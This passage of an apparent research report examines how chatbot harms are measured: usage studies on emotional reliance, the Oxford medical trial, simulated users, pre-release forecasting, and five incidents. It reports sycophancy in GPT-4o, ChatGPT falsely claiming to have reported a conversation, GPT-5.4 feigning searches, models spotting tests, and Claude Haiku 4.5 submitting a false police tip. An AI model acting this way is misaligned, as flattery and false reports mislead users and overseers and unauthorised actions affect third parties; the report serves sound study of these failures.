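OpenAI's rate for attachment is five times as high among users as among messages, because even attached users send plenty of ordinary messages. The gap can be much wider for milder kinds of use. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) cites a poll in which 27 per cent of Americans said they used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice or social connection. This is compatible with Anthropic's 2.9 per cent, since the poll counts even a person who asks about a break-up once and about spreadsheets fifty times.

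Definitions matter just as much. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) put personal guidance at about 6 per cent of conversations in March and April 2026. The new category included questions about careers, health and money, and the sample contained only one conversation per user, so the figure does not show that emotional use had doubled in a year. The treatment of fiction could also affect the results. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of how people's use of ChatGPT changes, found that 43.3 per cent of the conversations in which people treated it as a companion were roleplay, and 24.3 per cent concerned mental health. OpenAI instructed its classifiers to disregard stories, and Anthropic left roleplay out of its analysis of mood and resistance. Both choices are sensible ways to avoid mistaking fiction writers for lonely people, but they may also exclude some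 people who are lonely.

Even a rough count can help a developer decide what to fix. In the guidance study, Anthropic found flattery in 9 per cent of the conversations and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. It wrote training scenarios based on the ways users had pressed Claude to agree with them. It then tested the new model on real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user. In the conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered the user about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't credit the new training with all of the improvement.

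### Surveys that follow people for a year

A chat log contains only the chat, so researchers have to ask people about the rest of their lives. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to learn whether social use of chatbots predicts later loneliness, or whether loneliness predicts later use.

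They found both, but with different measures. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people whose chatbot use had increased became lonelier. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Together, the results do not establish a vicious circle of loneliness and chatbot use, because the evidence that chatbot use makes people lonelier comes from one question and the better measure did not confirm it.

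PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes Folk and Dunn's proposed explanation that easy but shallow conversations with a chatbot crowd out more rewarding ones with people. Their survey cannot confirm this because people chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, a weakness it shares with the year-long survey of Character.AI users.

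One experiment comes closer to showing a cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, spent more time with other people, and was still less lonely two weeks after going back to AI. But 84.4 per cent of participants used AI mainly for productivity, and without it some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to a chatbot.

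If this result holds up, conversations about practical tasks, such as spreadsheets and cover letters, account for part of the effect on loneliness. A classifier for affective cues would not flag these conversations, so a low rate of emotional conversations would be weaker evidence of safety than it first appears.

### Grief after an update

Companies sometimes change a chatbot's personality for all users at once, which lets researchers compare the periods before and after the change. Boles describes a 2026 study of two such changes by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less flattering.

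The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each change. Negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 per cent on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts about this kind of loss, roughly 20 per cent on the Replika forum and 15 per cent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in phrases such as "can't cope".

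The company chose the date of each change, so the rise in negative posts almost certainly came from the update rather than from unrelated events in users' lives. It is less clear how many people grieved. Upset users have more reason to post than contented ones, Reddit attracts enthusiasts, and some of the anger at GPT-5 may have been about the quality of its work. De Freitas also stresses that posts are not clinical assessments.

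The GPT-5 case shows a limit of tests that grade only a model's outputs. Less flattery is an improvement by almost any rubric, and the experiments on flattery suggest that it is better for users too. But people who had grown attached to the old model experienced the change as a loss, and comparing two models' replies doesn't measure how switching between them affects users. OpenAI had some warning of this from its November 2024 survey, which asked people whether they would be upset if ChatGPT's voice or "personality" changed significantly. Heavy users reported slightly more distress at the idea than others did.

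### Benefits that users describe

De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient. He does not consider the attachment itself a problem, but sees a danger in how it leaves people exposed to whatever the company does next. In OpenAI's survey, both heavy and ordinary users said ChatGPT had supported them in difficult emotional situations. The article *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports that people also describe companion chatbots as easy to talk to and free of judgement.

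Anthropic found that some people told Claude they had turned to it because they could not get or afford a professional. In the same study, 22 per cent of those seeking guidance mentioned that they had also looked for support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals, though the others may have had such support without mentioning it. These accounts deserve the same caution as accounts of harm, since a grateful message does not prove that the advice was good. But an evaluator who counts every emotional conversation as a risk will overstate the danger, and a company that responded by making its chatbot refuse such conversations could leave some people with no source of advice.

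### Whether it is attachment or addiction

Researchers disagree about what to call the pattern in the heaviest users. A 2026 review of 12 studies found no proof of true attachment to chatbots or of behavioural addiction. In psychology, attachment requires a lasting bond with a particular figure whom a person seeks out for comfort and misses when apart, and addiction requires losing control over a behaviour and continuing it despite serious harm.

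The evidence from platforms falls well short of that. OpenAI's survey asked whether people would be upset to lose access to ChatGPT temporarily, but someone who needed it to finish a work task might well agree. Sharma and colleagues inferred attachment from what people typed, and De Freitas's team inferred it from what people posted. The trial's questionnaires on dependence and problematic use come closer, but they rely on self-report, and the dependence scale was designed for relationships between people. Zhao's participants could evidently do without AI for two weeks, but people with a compulsion would be unlikely to volunteer for such a study.

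The sceptics are therefore right that nobody should quote OpenAI's 0.15 per cent as a rate of addiction. Their argument is a weaker reason for reassurance, because the people most likely to meet a strict definition of addiction rarely turn up in ordinary samples. Developers can identify such users from their records, but diagnosing them would require interviews with their consent, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic interviewed anyone for these platform studies.

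A developer also does not need to settle the diagnosis before acting. OpenAI's working definition of emotional reliance covers exclusive attachment to the model that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Someone who stops seeing friends to talk to a chatbot has a problem whether or not a psychiatrist would call it an addiction.

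## Whether tests and laboratory studies predict harm in real use

Before a release, a developer has test scores and perhaps an experiment with paid volunteers, but no records of real use. It has to assume that a model's score when tested alone predicts how well people do with it in a study, and that the study predicts what happens when people use the model in their own lives. Researchers have checked the first assumption several times, mostly with discouraging results, but the second is much harder to check.

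### The Oxford medical trial

The clearest check of the first step is a University of Oxford trial of medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in Britain to work out what was wrong with them in imaginary medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

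Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally used at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
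|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Odds 1.76 times those of chatbot users | No significant difference from chatbot users |

The odds ratio implies that the control group's rate of naming a condition was no more than about 48 per cent. People with a chatbot therefore did worse than people without one at identifying the illness, and about equally well at deciding what to do. The decision matters more for safety, since a patient who goes to hospital without knowing what illness they have can still get treatment. The trial shows that models which named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time gave their users no measurable advantage. It does not show that asking a chatbot is more dangerous than searching the web.

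The scoring probably exaggerates the gap in the first column. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that lists more conditions has more chances to be right. The second column doesn't have this problem. The gap there is smaller, and for Llama 3 it is not statistically significant.

### Where the information was lost

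In conversations with participants, the three models' replies included a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of cases. This was well below their scores when given the whole scenario, evidently because they had not received some of the information. The larger drop in accuracy came afterwards, because many participants left the right suggestion out of their final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7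 per cent were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers treat the different advice as inconsistency in the model, but only one user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would have asked the other user about this.

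*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the gap doctors close by taking a patient's history. It cites an older study of 80 new patients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper's own tests check whether a chatbot asks the key questions before it answers. A grader can see this in a transcript, so a test that grades outputs could catch part of the Oxford failure, now that an experiment with people has shown what to look for.

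### Benchmarks and simulated patients as predictors

Lower scores with real users would matter less if they rose and fell with benchmark scores, because developers could then predict them by adjusting the benchmark scores downwards. Bean and colleagues tested this with 236 questions from medical licensing exams that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. The models scored higher than their human users in 56 of 60 comparisons, but their exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' scores. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the benchmark while its users scored below 20 per cent.

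The researchers also repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than people on both measures, naming a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of 300 conversations and choosing the right action in 57.3 per cent. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

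If simulated patients had been a perfect guide, people would have scored ten points higher on scenarios where the simulated patients scored ten points higher, a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action and about zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were ten scenarios per model. The instructions to the simulated patient were also short, so a better simulator might have done better, but this one would have given a developer false confidence.

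The same problem appears outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning into conversations between people and a chatbot. The model's accuracy on each question when working alone had a correlation of about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. If the two measured the same thing, the correlation would have been at least 0.88, even with random variation. GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them. Users made GPT-4o's task harder by asking vague questions, and they caught some of the smaller model's mistakes. A benchmark can therefore overstate how much users gain from a better model.

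Chang and colleagues also trained a simulated user on some of these real conversations, which raised its correlation with human results on new questions by 22 to 26 points. This is encouraging, but the method requires a study with people first, to collect the conversations.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* found that direct comparisons between simulated and real users were scarce in 2025. Two larger comparisons have appeared since. Both use τ-bench, a customer-service test in which an AI agent handles tasks such as changing a flight or returning a purchase.

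Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the customer's place in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. They scored each simulator out of 100 by averaging six measures. Four concern behaviour: style of writing, how much information the customer gives at a time, requests for clarification, and reactions to mistakes. The other two concern how often the agent succeeds and how the customer rates it. For each behaviour, the comparison is:

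similarity = 100 × 2 × the smaller value ÷ (simulator's value + people's value)

Simulated users made the agent's job easier, so it succeeded more often with them than with people. They were too cooperative and gave all their details at once. When the agent made a mistake, they tried something else without complaint, where a person might have complained. A similarity score compared the simulators' behavior with people's. For example, if people expressed uncertainty in 10 of every 100 messages and a simulator did so in 30, the similarity would be 50. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another.

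Better models will not necessarily solve this. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more lifelike. Four models trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the general-purpose models.

Tests with simulated users can err in both directions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers made an AI agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. They were least like the real people who spoke Indian English or African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rate also changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer, so results from tests with different simulators are hard to compare.

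This evidence all concerns refunds and flights. It doesn't show how well a simulated user matches a person in psychosis, which would take records of real crises to establish. Developers of new tests still rely on simulation. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six turns, so the benchmark can't measure how human users react, even though its title refers to impact on humans.

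### Forecasting a model's replies before release

OpenAI has directly tested whether a model's behaviour before release predicts its behaviour afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model wrote the next reply, and a grader measured the share of replies that broke a rule. The researchers used this share as their forecast of the rate in real use, which the same grader measured after the release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

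The researchers compared this method with the hard cases in OpenAI's system cards. For problems whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 per cent of the time, and the hard cases 54 per cent, little better than chance. The comparison probably rests on few cases (12 and 7 correct out of 13 would give these percentages), and a very large change in a hard-case score may be a better guide than a small one. Still, a modest improvement on a system card's hard cases does not necessarily mean fewer bad replies in ordinary use.

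The new method performed less well when compared with simply assuming that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its overall accuracy was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate really changed. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, but common problems tend to stay common, so even a crude forecast would produce a high correlation.

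One forecast badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

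Another advantage of real conversations is that a model is less likely to take them for tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, a copy of GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The conventional tests covered subjects such as coding, mathematics and deceptive behaviour, so the results may differ for conversations about mental health. On all three of the study's measures of test awareness, the simulated releases came close to real use.

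Outsiders can run a weaker version using WildChat's public conversations. This version correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would do better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. OpenAI's own sample is also incomplete because it leaves out temporary chats and users who do not share their data for model improvement. Some people may well choose those settings for their most sensitive conversations.

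These are still forecasts of what a model will write, so they cover only part of the distance between a release test and harm.

### The four-week trial beside the usage data

The MIT and OpenAI programme is unusual in having both an experiment and records of real use for the same product. Phang and colleagues found that heavy users were important in both. In the trial, those who talked longest reported more dependence and had more emotional conversations. On the platform, the heaviest voice users triggered every emotional classifier more often than a random sample of voice users did, and triggered some, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

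This agreement gives the experiment only limited support, because people in both studies chose how long to talk. Neither study can therefore separate cause from effect, and their results could agree but still be misleading about the cause. In the trial, people who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, and people who used it more then socialised less. The correlations were weak, at −0.09 and −0.22.

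Emotional conversations were much more common with voice than with text on the platform, but not clearly so in the trial, where the researchers assigned voice or text at random. The likely reason for the difference is self-selection, since people seeking such conversations tend to choose voice.

Both results can be correct because they concern different questions. If a developer had used the trial to forecast the number of emotional conversations in a new voice mode, the forecast would have been far too low. A developer with only the platform data might have removed voice to reduce emotional use, but many users would probably have typed those conversations instead.

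### How study conditions differ from real use

Self-selection and assigned tasks both threaten a study's ecological validity, the degree to which its conditions resemble real use closely enough for the results to carry over. Some participants in the four-week trial had to discuss a treasured memory when they might have wanted help with a spreadsheet, or use a voice they would not have chosen. Phang and colleagues expect that this reduced emotional use, which is mostly voluntary. In the Oxford trial, participants read about a headache they did not have. A real patient would have been more frightened, but could also have answered a question about the pain from experience.

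Payment changes people's reasons for taking part. The Oxford participants received £2.25 each, but someone with real chest pain has a much stronger reason to read a reply carefully. Chang and colleagues added ten cents for each correct answer to make people try harder. In the four-week trial, the $100 payment may have kept people talking to a chatbot they would otherwise have stopped using.

Daily use in that trial averaged 5.3 minutes. Fang and colleagues watched for extreme use throughout and saw none, so the trial has no data on extreme users, the group of most concern.

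Vulnerable people are also missing from the trial. It admitted only adults fluent in English, so it provides no evidence about teenagers. Its rule against missing daily tasks could also have excluded people in a crisis. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly study vulnerable users. Chatbots may affect these users differently from the average participant, not just more strongly. Participants who were more dependent after the first week ended the month less dependent with the engaging voice than with text, although one might fear the opposite from a more expressive chatbot.

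Novelty can distort results in either direction. Nearly 70 per cent of participants in the four-week trial had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, so the results partly reflect people getting used to it. In the Oxford study of companionship, much of a warm chatbot's initial appeal wore off, so a short study would have overstated how appealing the chatbot was.

Finally, a model may have been replaced by the time a study of it is published. The Oxford medical team collected its data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that users will necessarily benefit. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, a newer product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies.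 That test graded advice on written cases, so it cannot show whether the communication failures from the Oxford trial have become rarer.

### Mechanisms, rates and ethics

Researchers who run these experiments can reply that an experiment can establish a mechanism, such as people leaving out a symptom because they don't know it matters, and that they never aimed to predict a rate. That finding may apply to models after GPT-4o, because every medical chatbot depends on what its users mention. The figure of 34.5 per cent is much less likely to hold, since it depends on ten particular scenarios and three old models. To learn how often the mechanism causes harm, researchers would need records of real use and a way to find out what happened to the patients.

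This reply defends the experiments well, but it also limits what a developer can conclude from them. Finding a harmful mechanism in a study is a reason to change the product, but a study that finds no harm in healthy adults is weak evidence that the product is safe for people in crisis.

Ethical limits make the gap between studies and real use hard to close. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and recommend moving to more realistic conditions only after models succeed in these scenarios. Phang and colleagues think that ChatGPT users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, especially one that looks for harm. A company that followed this rule could not secretly give half its heaviest users a warmer chatbot to see who became dependent.

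Weidinger and colleagues recommend comparing tests before release with monitoring afterwards to improve the early tests. OpenAI has now done this for its models' replies. A developer could do the same for users by publishing a prediction, based on a trial, of how much their dependence will change, then giving the trial's questionnaire to consenting users after the release. None of these studies has done so, so whether laboratory results predict harm in real use remains largely untested.

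## Tracing known incidents back to the test that could have caught them

Evaluators can also start from an incident that has already caused harm, look for the easiest test that would have revealed the fault, and ask why nobody ran it or acted on the result. Five well-known cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public information to try this, although xAI, the company behind Grok, has disclosed much less than OpenAI or Anthropic.

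### Five questions about an incident

The evaluator asks five questions in order. A "yes" to any of the first four leads straight to the last.

1. Does the failure appear in one reply? A single prompt and a grader can then find it.
2. Does it appear only over a long conversation? Finding it takes a script with many turns, or a simulated user.
3. Does it appear only with a real person over days or weeks? This calls for a trial or records of real use.
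4. Does it appear only at scale? Evaluators then need a pilot, a forecast or data on a whole population.
5. Did a suitable test exist at the time, and would its result have changed the decision?

Tests of single replies and scripted conversations belong to the capability layer. Trials and usage records belong to the human interaction layer, and population data belongs to the systemic layer. When an AI agent acts on websites instead of chatting, a single task is the equivalent of a single reply.

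The last question separates problems that need different remedies. If no test existed, researchers have to invent one. If the developer had a test that measured the wrong thing, or saw a bad result and released the system anyway, another benchmark may not help.

This order favours model tests. If one bad reply and a month of growing dependence both contributed to a harm, the case is classified under the reply. That suits a developer looking for the earliest warning, but it does not establish what caused the harm.

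### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A week later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see the problem in early usage, and they changed the system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

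The update had generally done well in OpenAI's automated tests of chat behaviour, mathematics and coding. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers who talked to the model before launch said it felt slightly off, but they meant its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's rules for its models discouraged such behaviour.

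OpenAI therefore had to choose between the testers' unease and the good results from the automated tests and the A/B test, and it launched because users had responded well. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting those results over the testers.

A test of single replies could have caught this. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes users' complaints about individual messages, including one that praised a business idea. OpenAI also had suitable tools. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that in March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released classifiers that measure, among other things, how a chatbot validates its users.

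The A/B test shows that more evaluation with people is not always enough. It used real users in real conditions, but its results were misleading because it measured whether they liked the replies. People tend to like flattery, as later experiments confirmed. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and it thinks this probably made the flattery worse. The test therefore judged the model partly by the same kind of approval it had been trained on.

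A poor sycophancy score, with examples attached, would probably have been enough to stop the launch. OpenAI had already debated holding the update back, and it reversed course within days once the evidence was clear. However, OpenAI says that it used its tests for hallucination and deception more to follow progress than to block releases, and it might have treated a sycophancy test the same way. It has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

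### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI that August. The family's claims in the *First Amended Complaint* are allegations, and the litigation is still at an early stage. In August 2026 the judge was approving a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

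The family alleges that Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, and that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, yet OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. The software allegedly rated the self-harm risk of the last photograph he uploaded at 0 per cent.

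OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

Both sides could be right about the messages. A grader that checks only whether a reply recommends help would have passed more than 100 of them, but evaluators would have learned nothing from those passes about the other messages.

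If the allegations are accurate, some of the replies were dangerous by themselves, but tests with single prompts apparently did not catch this. According to the family, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives GPT-4o a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single prompts, but only 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns. The second set may also have contained harder cases, so length may not explain the whole difference. Still, OpenAI said on the day the family sued that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, it said, a chatbot might mention a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later. The failure therefore belongs with failures in long conversations. A scripted test of such conversations would have been feasible before GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but the score the family cites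 came out four months after Adam's death.

The family also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch before Google, and that it dropped an earlier rule telling ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. Dropping the rule matters because a model that follows a bad policy perfectly can still pass a test that grades its outputs. But refusal isn't obviously the better policy for people who have nobody else to talk to.

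The family also alleges that the moderation software produced its scores in real time. If a court agrees, OpenAI's monitoring detected the danger but the company did not respond to it, and more release testing would not have fixed that.

### Allan Brooks's month of delusion

In 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. He was 47 and had no history of mental illness, according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Toronto Life reports that within 36 messages the chatbot was telling him he had "pierced the veil". Over nearly a month, it convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. It also urged him to warn American government agencies about security flaws.

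Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, obtained the transcript of more than a million words with Brooks's permission. He applied some of the classifiers OpenAI had released in March 2025. In a sample of 200 messages, they labelled more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90 per cent as affirming that he was unique.

Adler analysed a conversation that he already knew had gone badly, and the published percentages do not show how often the same labels appear in harmless conversations. The figures would be more convincing with that comparison. If half of all ordinary chats received the same labels, OpenAI could not have used them to find Brooks.

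The largest study of such cases, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), has the same problem. It analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages. The most common form, found in 36.3 per cent of the chatbots' messages, was the reflective summary, which rephrases what the user has said. In these logs the chatbot often went on to inflate the user's ideas, but good tutors and therapists also rephrase what people tell them. A developer would need logs from unharmed users to know what level should cause alarm.

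Another, much simpler fault appeared when Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT told him that it had done so and that people would review the case. OpenAI confirmed to Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, that ChatGPT has no such ability. An evaluator could have found this fault with one prompt. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, offering the transcripts, and received generic advice, including how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

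The signs were therefore visible in single replies, although the delusion took weeks to develop and involved a real person. Transluce found the same problem in GPT-4o using short tests with simulated users, but its study came out more than a year after Brooks's experience, when researchers knew far more about what to look for.

Brooks's conversations took place in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update, and Adam Raine died before the update was released, so apparently it harmed neither of them. By then GPT-4o had been on the market for about a year, and a bad test result would have helped only if it had led OpenAI to change or withdraw an established product. OpenAI's answers to Brooks give little reason to think that one more warning would have done so.

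### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people to show them nearly undressed or in sexual poses. Most of the people were women, and some of the pictures showed minors. Grok posted many of the results publicly. xAI restricted the feature after a public outcry and inquiries by several governments.

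One request and one image were enough to show this failure. A red team could have tested for it with photographs of consenting adults and checked whether the system refused. Refusals of this general kind were technically possible, since ChatGPT had declined to create an image of a famous public figure, according to the Raine complaint.

A trial that measured the well-being of Grok's users would probably have missed the harm, because the users got the pictures they wanted. The people harmed were those in the photographs, many of whom may never have used Grok. The DeepMind framework's human interaction layer covers people who only encounter a system's output, but an evaluator has to remember to include them.

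Testing one image would also not have predicted how many people would ask for such images. That depended on the product around the model, which put an image editor next to other people's photographs and published the results. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes sexual images made without consent as well documented, but finds little systematic evidence of how common or severe such harms are.

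It is unclear whether a test would have changed xAI's decision. Its release reports covered none of the social impacts that Reuel and colleagues looked for, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company failed to test for the problem or knew about it and went ahead. If it knew, it would have learned nothing new from a better test.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website, indicating that it might have information about a real unsolved killing, although it had none. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic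 told them 81 days later, on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. The company attributes most of these actions to "persistence", in which Claude gets around an obstacle instead of stopping. The Philadelphia case looks different, because the public accounts mention no obstacle. The model's assignment was to visit strangers' websites and act there.

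An evaluator could have tested this in a closed environment by giving the model copies of websites with sensitive forms and recording whether it submitted the forms. The failure would have appeared within one task. Trials with users would have added nothing, since no user was involved.

But Haiku 4.5 was already in public use, so the decision that mattered here was whether to let it act on live websites, not whether to release it. Before anyone ran a test, someone reviewing the plan could have objected that a program that fills in forms on random pages will sooner or later reach one with real consequences. The case fits Leveson's argument about unsafe interactions among components.

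### What the five cases have in common

| Case | Where the failure first showed | Suitable test at the time | Would the result have changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | One reply | The tools existed, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy | Probably, since OpenAI had debated holding the update back |
| Adam Raine (as alleged) | A long conversation | Feasible, but the family says OpenAI relied on single prompts | Unknown; the alleged warnings during use led to no intervention |
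| Allan Brooks | One reply for the flattery and the false promise; weeks for the delusion | OpenAI's own classifiers | Doubtful, for a product already in wide use |
| Grok images | One image | Ordinary red teaming | Unknown; xAI may have known already |
| False police tip | One task on a website | Easy to build with copies of websites | Probably, but the decision concerned the exercise, not a release |

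In all five cases, at least part of the failure was visible in the system's output, without a long trial or national statistics. This is good evidence that model tests can find more than trivial problems.

These five incidents are poor evidence of how often this is true. Even if they were a random sample of all incidents, five out of five would be compatible with a true share as low as 55 per cent (0.55⁵ is about 0.05). They are also far from random. Three involve ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, and all five became famous partly because there was a transcript, a picture or a log, so a search for well-documented incidents will mostly find failures that appear in outputs.

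The last column of the table is more worrying than the others. In the GPT-4o case, expert testers had voiced doubts before the launch. Brooks wrote to the company, and the Raine family alleges that software had flagged hundreds of messages. In these cases, a rule about who must act on a warning would have helped more than better detection.

### Whether better model tests would have been enough

A sceptic could conclude from the same table that developers don't need the two outer layers of evaluation. Model tests could have caught most of these failures, and they are cheaper than trials and quick enough to run before a release. The only evaluation with users that OpenAI is known to have run on the April update made the decision worse. On this view, developers should write more and longer conversation tests, cover flattery and web forms in them, and leave the study of society to academics.

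This is mostly right about how to detect these particular faults, but it doesn't explain how a developer learns which tests to write. The classifiers that Adler used came from research by OpenAI and MIT on how people use ChatGPT emotionally. Moore and colleagues found in the logs of harmed users that when people expressed violent thoughts, chatbots discouraged them in only 16.7 per cent of cases and encouraged or facilitated them in 33.3 per cent. The logs contain just 82 such messages, so the percentages are rough, but a developer could turn the finding into a test immediately.

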